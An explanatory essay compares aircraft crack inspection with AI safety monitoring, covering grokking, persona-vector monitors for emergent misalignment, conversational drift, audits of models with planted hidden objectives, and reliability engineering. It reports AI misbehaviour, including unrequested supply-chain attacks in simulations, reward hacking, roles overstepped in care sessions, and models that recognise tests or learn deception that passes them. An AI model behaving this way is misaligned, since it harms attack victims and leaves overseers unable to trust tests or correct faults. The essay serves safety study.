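A cracked aircraft flies normally until it breaks. An AI model could fail in a similar way if something inside it changed slowly while its behaviour stayed the same. Researchers have found one clear example of such a change, in a tiny network that learned to add.

In 2022 Power and colleagues reported that small networks sometimes memorise their training examples, fail on other examples for a long time, and then suddenly learn the general rule. They called this grokking. The same year Barak and colleagues proposed looking for progress measures, quantities that improve smoothly before a sudden change in performance and help cause it.

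Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found two such measures by working out how a network did addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums for 40,000 passes. It soon got every training example right, but its accuracy on the other sums stayed low until around pass 10,000, then rose to nearly 100%.

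The network had learned to treat numbers as rotations. For inputs a and b, it scored each possible answer c roughly by adding up terms of the form

cos(w(a + b − c))

where w is 2π/113 times a whole number. Each term is largest when c is the correct answer. The network used five values of w, and removing those five reduced its accuracy to the level of guessing. Removing the other 95% of possible values slightly improved it.

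Nanda and colleagues could therefore measure the network's error with only the five useful frequencies left in, and again with only those five removed. Both measures changed steadily before test accuracy jumped. The network first memorised answers, then gradually built the general method, and finally lost the memorised answers. Test accuracy jumped during this last stage, after the general method was in place.

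*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the simple mathematics behind such jumps. If an internal score s rises smoothly but the system passes a test only when s reaches a level τ, the result flips from fail to pass all at once. A flight tests a cracked wing in the same way, since K rises smoothly but the wing either holds or breaks.

However, researchers knew what to measure only because they had taken the finished network apart. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reports that researchers usually derive progress measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training. Engineers do something similar when they study a wreck to learn where to inspect the rest of the fleet. This approach would work for other networks that learn the same task in the same way, but for a new ability or fault in a large model, researchers don't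 yet have a completed mechanism to derive a measure from.

The review also describes a theory of grokking as a competition between memorising and general methods. The theory correctly predicted two new effects, including "ungrokking", in which a network loses the general rule it had learned. This theory, which covers small networks, is the nearest thing to a growth law for any of these internal changes. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) still lists predicting when a model will learn a specific ability as one of the field's goals.

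### Character shifts during fine-tuning

For large models, researchers have a cruder tool called a persona vector. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A persona vector is the average difference between the activations when a model shows a trait, such as flattery, and when it does not. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) extracts vectors for 53 traits by prompting models to act with and without each one. Adding a trait's vector to the activations can strengthen the trait, which is evidence that the vector is related to the behaviour.

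The vectors also seem to last. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors taken from an early stage of a model's training still changed the behaviour of the finished model. This matters because tracking growth during training requires a measure that keeps its meaning throughout.

The fault to track is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues described in 2025. Models fine-tuned on a narrow set of examples, such as insecure code or harmful medical advice, also began to give dangerous advice on unrelated subjects.

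Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tested whether activations could reveal this as it developed. They took seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, and found a direction for each:

d = (h₊ − h₋) / |h₊ − h₋|

Here h₊ is the average of 150 sets of activations under prompts that encourage the trait, and h₋ is the average of 150 under prompts that oppose it. They fine-tuned four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral questions through each model and calculated how far its average activations had moved along each direction since the start of fine-tuning.

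A statistical model estimated the rate of misaligned answers from the seven movements. Nghiem and colleagues called a checkpoint (a saved stage of training) dangerous if more than 6% of its answers to a separate set of questions were misaligned. They calibrated the monitor on four sets of training examples and tested it on three others, which produced 217 dangerous checkpoints and 251 safe ones.

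| What the monitor used | Dangerous checkpoints missed, of 217 | False alarms, of 251 |
|---|---|---|
| All seven trait movements | 4 | 5 |
| One combined measure of movement | 41 | 12 |
| A persona vector for "evil" | 8 | 64 |
| Total size of the change in activations | 52 | 5 |
| Training loss, the usual measure of progress | 102 | 40 |

This is a very good detector, but it gave almost no early warning. In four of 24 runs that became dangerous, the alarm came before the behaviour crossed the threshold. In 16 it came at the same checkpoint, and in four it came afterwards. The average lead was 0.4 training steps, with checks ten steps apart. Two chances to catch the fault would need a lead of about 20 steps.

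The design partly explains this. Nghiem and colleagues trained the monitor to estimate the current rate of misaligned answers and set the alarm at 6%, the same rate that defined danger. This is like an inspector reporting a crack only once it reaches the critical length. A lower alarm level might give more notice. All five false alarms came from runs that later became dangerous, which suggests the monitor was detecting something real a little early.

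A harder problem is that no single number characterizes this fault as K characterizes a crack, because the same amount of movement can accompany different behavior. Two runs of Llama 3.1 8B moved equally far on the combined measure, but one gave 4.0% misaligned answers and the other 29.2%. In a matched experiment, Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned models on good or dangerous answers to the same questions about extreme sports. Training on good answers moved one model 72% as far as training on dangerous ones.

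The monitor's calibration also transfers poorly to other setups. When fine-tuning adjusted all the model's weights instead of a small added set, the monitor missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints. On a larger Qwen model, it missed all of them before recalibration and 16% afterward. It also failed on models that were misaligned before fine-tuning began, because it measures only change from the starting point. Similarly, an inspection that measured only crack growth since the previous inspection would have missed the 25 mm flaw in the F-111 that left the factory with it.

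This fault may also be too unstable to have a growth law. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found that it depended on seemingly minor properties of the training data. Internal signals sometimes changed, but not reliably when the behaviour did. Counting training steps is no substitute for a reliable signal. *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics* (2026) found that the step count alone did not help predict when a small network's performance on unfamiliar data would start to fall.

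The lack of warning matters less than it would in an aircraft, because nobody is relying on the model yet. A developer who finds the fault at the checkpoint where it appears can go back to the previous checkpoint and change the training data. This kind of monitoring is useful as a factory inspection, before the product enters service.

### Drift within a conversation

A language model's behavior can change in service even though its weights stay fixed, because each reply depends on everything earlier in the conversation. Over a long session, the model may stop behaving like the assistant its developer trained.

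Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, studied this in 57 real sessions, mostly programming, that volunteers had donated. The models in these sessions were agents, meaning they ran commands and edited files as well as talking. At chosen points the team copied the session, asked the copy an unrelated question, such as which programming language it liked best, and then deleted the copy, so the question never entered the original session. Engineers cannot do the same with metal, because they cannot copy a wing in mid-flight and test the copy to destruction.

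Another AI model scored the answers from 0 to 3 for how closely they matched the usual assistant manner. The drift was the difference between the scores after the real session and after meaningless text of the same length. In the main comparison, Ding and colleagues put 23 models through one session of 9,643 agent steps, and 17 of them dropped by at least 0.30 points.

Drift often appeared by the first measurement and then stayed. Coding agents routinely summarise the earlier conversation to save space, but this did not reliably remove the drift. One short exchange reminding the model of its role restored the usual manner in nearly all the models tested, though control experiments suggest other interruptions may work too. A fault that appears early and then stays level has no growth to extrapolate, and limiting session length, as the safe-life approach would, might not prevent it.

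Elsewhere the drift looks more like growth. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) analysed 449 sessions in which voice assistants talked with older adults. In sessions on physical wellness, the assistant strayed from its task or overstepped its role in 3% of turns during the first tenth of the session, rising to a peak of 38% between 60% and 70% of the way through. The drift then eased, whereas cracks do not shrink.

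Results also depend on how drift is measured. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured drift from activations and found it most often in conversations about therapy and philosophy, while coding conversations stayed generally stable. Ding and colleagues found drift in coding sessions by asking questions. Both results may be right, because Ding and colleagues measured manner and their sessions were often very long and full of tool use.

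Drift in an agent's memory may be the best match for a fault that grows in service. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) tested agents that keep notes from one session to the next. The agents became less reliable as their notes drifted, for example through repeated compression, even though the weights never changed. Their replies could still look well formed, much as a lap joint can look sound from the outside for years while it corrodes inside.

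This candidate is easy to measure, because tests on copies are easy to run and a developer could repeat them hourly. But nobody has established a critical size. A model that names a favourite programming language has drifted on Ding and colleagues' scale without endangering anyone, although they did find that drift sometimes went with longer answers and broken formatting rules. Until someone connects drift scores to harm, an operator can't tell how much drift is too much.

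### Steps between versions

The fourth candidate is a more serious behaviour: attacking targets outside the assigned task. In September 2026 The Next Web reported that the UK AI Security Institute had tested how often OpenAI's models did this in a simulation, with OpenAI's filters against cyber-attacks switched off. GPT-5.6 Sol completed an unrequested supply-chain attack, which tampers with software the victim relies on, in 6.3% of runs. A pre-release version of its successor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in 29.2%.

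The rate is measurable, and detecting it takes few runs. If runs are independent, 47 give a 95% chance of seeing at least one attack at the lower rate, and nine are enough at the higher one. But completing an attack requires both the tendency to attack and the skill to succeed. A more skilful model would score higher even if it tried no more often, so the fourfold rise does not by itself show that the successor's character was worse.

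Two points cannot establish a growth law, and there may not be one. The Boeing 707's longer tailplane was a new structure with a weak point that inspecting the older tailplane would not have revealed. A new AI model differs from its predecessor at least as much. Nanda and colleagues mention earlier research in which making a model as little as 30% larger led to reward hacking, in which the model exploited flaws in its scoring instead of doing the task.

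As with capabilities that arrive in steps, the time to test is before each release, because the developer would have no warning between releases that the next version will be worse. The UK institute tested before release.

### Audits with planted faults

All four candidates depend on tests that find the fault when it is there. The AI counterpart of a cracked test specimen is a model in which researchers have planted a fault for auditors to find. Researchers often call these models "model organisms", and Sharkey and colleagues include them among the ways to check whether a method for explaining a network works.

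In a 2025 trial, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective: exploiting known errors in the system that scored its answers. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong. Three found the objective, and the one that failed had no access to the model's weights or training data. At the 95% confidence level that engineers use for crack detection, three successes in four attempts show only that the detection rate is at least about 25%.

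Later that year Anthropic gave the same problem to AI agents. A single agent found the hidden objective in 10 to 13% of attempts, and a system that combined many investigations found it in 42%.

Nghiem and colleagues also planted faults, and their monitor detected a much higher share of them. It missed 1.8% of dangerous checkpoints, with the upper end of the 95% range at 3.6%, so it easily meets the Air Force's 90% standard for a detectable crack. The two Anthropic figures are lower partly because the auditors had to work out what the fault was, while the monitor looked for one kind of fault that its makers had defined in advance.

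Whether such rates apply to natural faults depends on how closely the planted faults resemble them. A fatigue crack that engineers grow in a specimen follows the same physics as one in a wing. There is no guarantee that planted AI faults behave like natural ones, and planting them is itself unreliable. One of Nghiem and colleagues' data sets was designed to cause misalignment but did not do so in any of their four models.

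Their monitor's detection rate also depended on which faults its calibration included. When they withheld all the examples of harmful advice, it missed only 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints. When they withheld the examples about extreme sports, the only ones outside the advice category that had made all four models misaligned, it missed 68%. The monitor needed enough examples of real danger for each model, and a natural fault of an unfamiliar kind might resemble none of them.

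Auditors in such trials also know they are in a trial, much as the Comet team knew which window corners to watch. An auditor who suspects a planted objective will search harder than a tester who has seen fifty clean models in a row. For that reason alone, trials with planted faults probably overestimate how often routine testing would find a fault, though someone could reduce the bias by adding a faulty model to routine testing without telling the testers.

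### When the test changes the fault

A crack grows at the same rate whether or not anyone inspects it, and finding one cannot make the next one harder to detect.

Training can leave a model with hidden failures, as a former ExxonMobil engineer explains in *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. The essay uses a distinction from refinery maintenance. An evident failure, such as a flat tyre, shows itself in normal operation. A hidden failure, such as a flat spare tyre or an emergency valve that has stuck open, does not. Hidden failures are worse because people usually discover them during another emergency.

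When testers find that a model deceives them in a staged situation, the obvious response of training it until it passes rewards anything that produces a pass, including better deception. The essay concludes that the field has a method for turning evident failures into hidden ones.

For example, suppose a test catches 90 of 100 faulty models, and the developer trains those 90 until they pass. If training repairs 60 of them and teaches the other 30 to behave well only on the test, 40 faulty models remain, including the ten the test missed at the start. All 40 now pass, but a developer who trusted the test's 90% detection rate would expect only ten faulty models to remain.

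AI models also increasingly recognise tests, so some may pass without any training on the test itself.

An AI model trained not to show symptoms of a defect might show none, even if the defect remained. Structures offer only a weak parallel. Repairing the jammed gate at Surfside removed one symptom, but the slab kept dripping and cracking.

The objection does not apply to the ageing of a flight-delay forecast, which gains nothing from a good score. It is weaker when the developer keeps a test out of training and responds to a failure by finding and removing the cause, for instance in the training data. But if the developer builds several versions and releases whichever one passes, that still selects for passing, though less strongly than training does.

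Reading a model's activations instead of its answers might get around concealment. Nghiem and colleagues chose activations partly for that reason, but they exclude deliberately hidden faults and models that recognise tests from what their evaluation can guarantee. Developers can also use internal measures in training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes adding a trait's persona vector during fine-tuning so that the model has less need to shift in that direction itself. This may well prevent the trait, but a low reading on the same vector is then weaker evidence that the trait is absent.

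### The reply from reliability researchers

Researchers adapting reliability methods to AI keep records that account for continuing changes in the system under test. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions, and evidence. The evidence is no longer valid once the model, its tools or its data change. They treat each change as a repair, so it gets a version number, new independent tests, and a comparison of the failure rate before and after.

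On this view, retraining a model that failed a test does not restore earlier confidence in it. The retrained model is like a repaired part with no service history, and passing the test that prompted the retraining is only weak evidence that it is sound. Pan and colleagues would apply the same rule to systems that modify themselves, and would have a person confirm any important change.

They also want controls that do not depend on the model's honesty. A separate program should check each action against what the model is allowed to do, and the model should be unable to switch that program off. Because the program checks the action itself, a fault that testing missed can become evident when the model acts on it, ideally before any harm.

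Self-driving cars provide an example of measured improvement. Test operators in California had to report each time a car left autonomous mode, and the records from December 2017 to November 2019 also give the miles driven. Pan and colleagues fitted a monthly trend in these events per mile. The rate fell by about 7% a month for Cruise and 14% for Pony AI. At Cruise's pace, 42% of the original rate would remain after a year. Waymo's rate fell by 2% a month, too little to distinguish from no change, and Zoox's was flat.

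The calculation requires the amount of use as well as the number of events. Pan and colleagues found no comparable field records for AI agents, only collections of incident reports that don't give the total number of tasks or hours. The UK institute's figures do have a denominator, but it is the number of simulated runs. Nobody can yet say how often agents in ordinary use go outside their assigned task, or whether the rate is rising.

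Counting failures also works only if they are frequent enough to count and mild enough to survive. Pan and colleagues express risk as the chance of a violation multiplied by its average severity, and they note that most agent failures are harmless while a few are catastrophic. Fleet records would be good for finding a common, minor fault, but would be little help in finding one that appears once, when a model has an unusual opportunity to do harm.

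In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise AI developers for arguing that a model is safe because tests at release found nothing wrong. They say aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that testing is one part of the argument for their safety. They want AI developers to weigh such decisions before building anything, including whether to adopt a design that performs better but obscures the model's written reasoning. The makers of the Silver Bridge faced a similar choice when they picked a stronger steel and a chain design in which inspectors could not see the critical crack.
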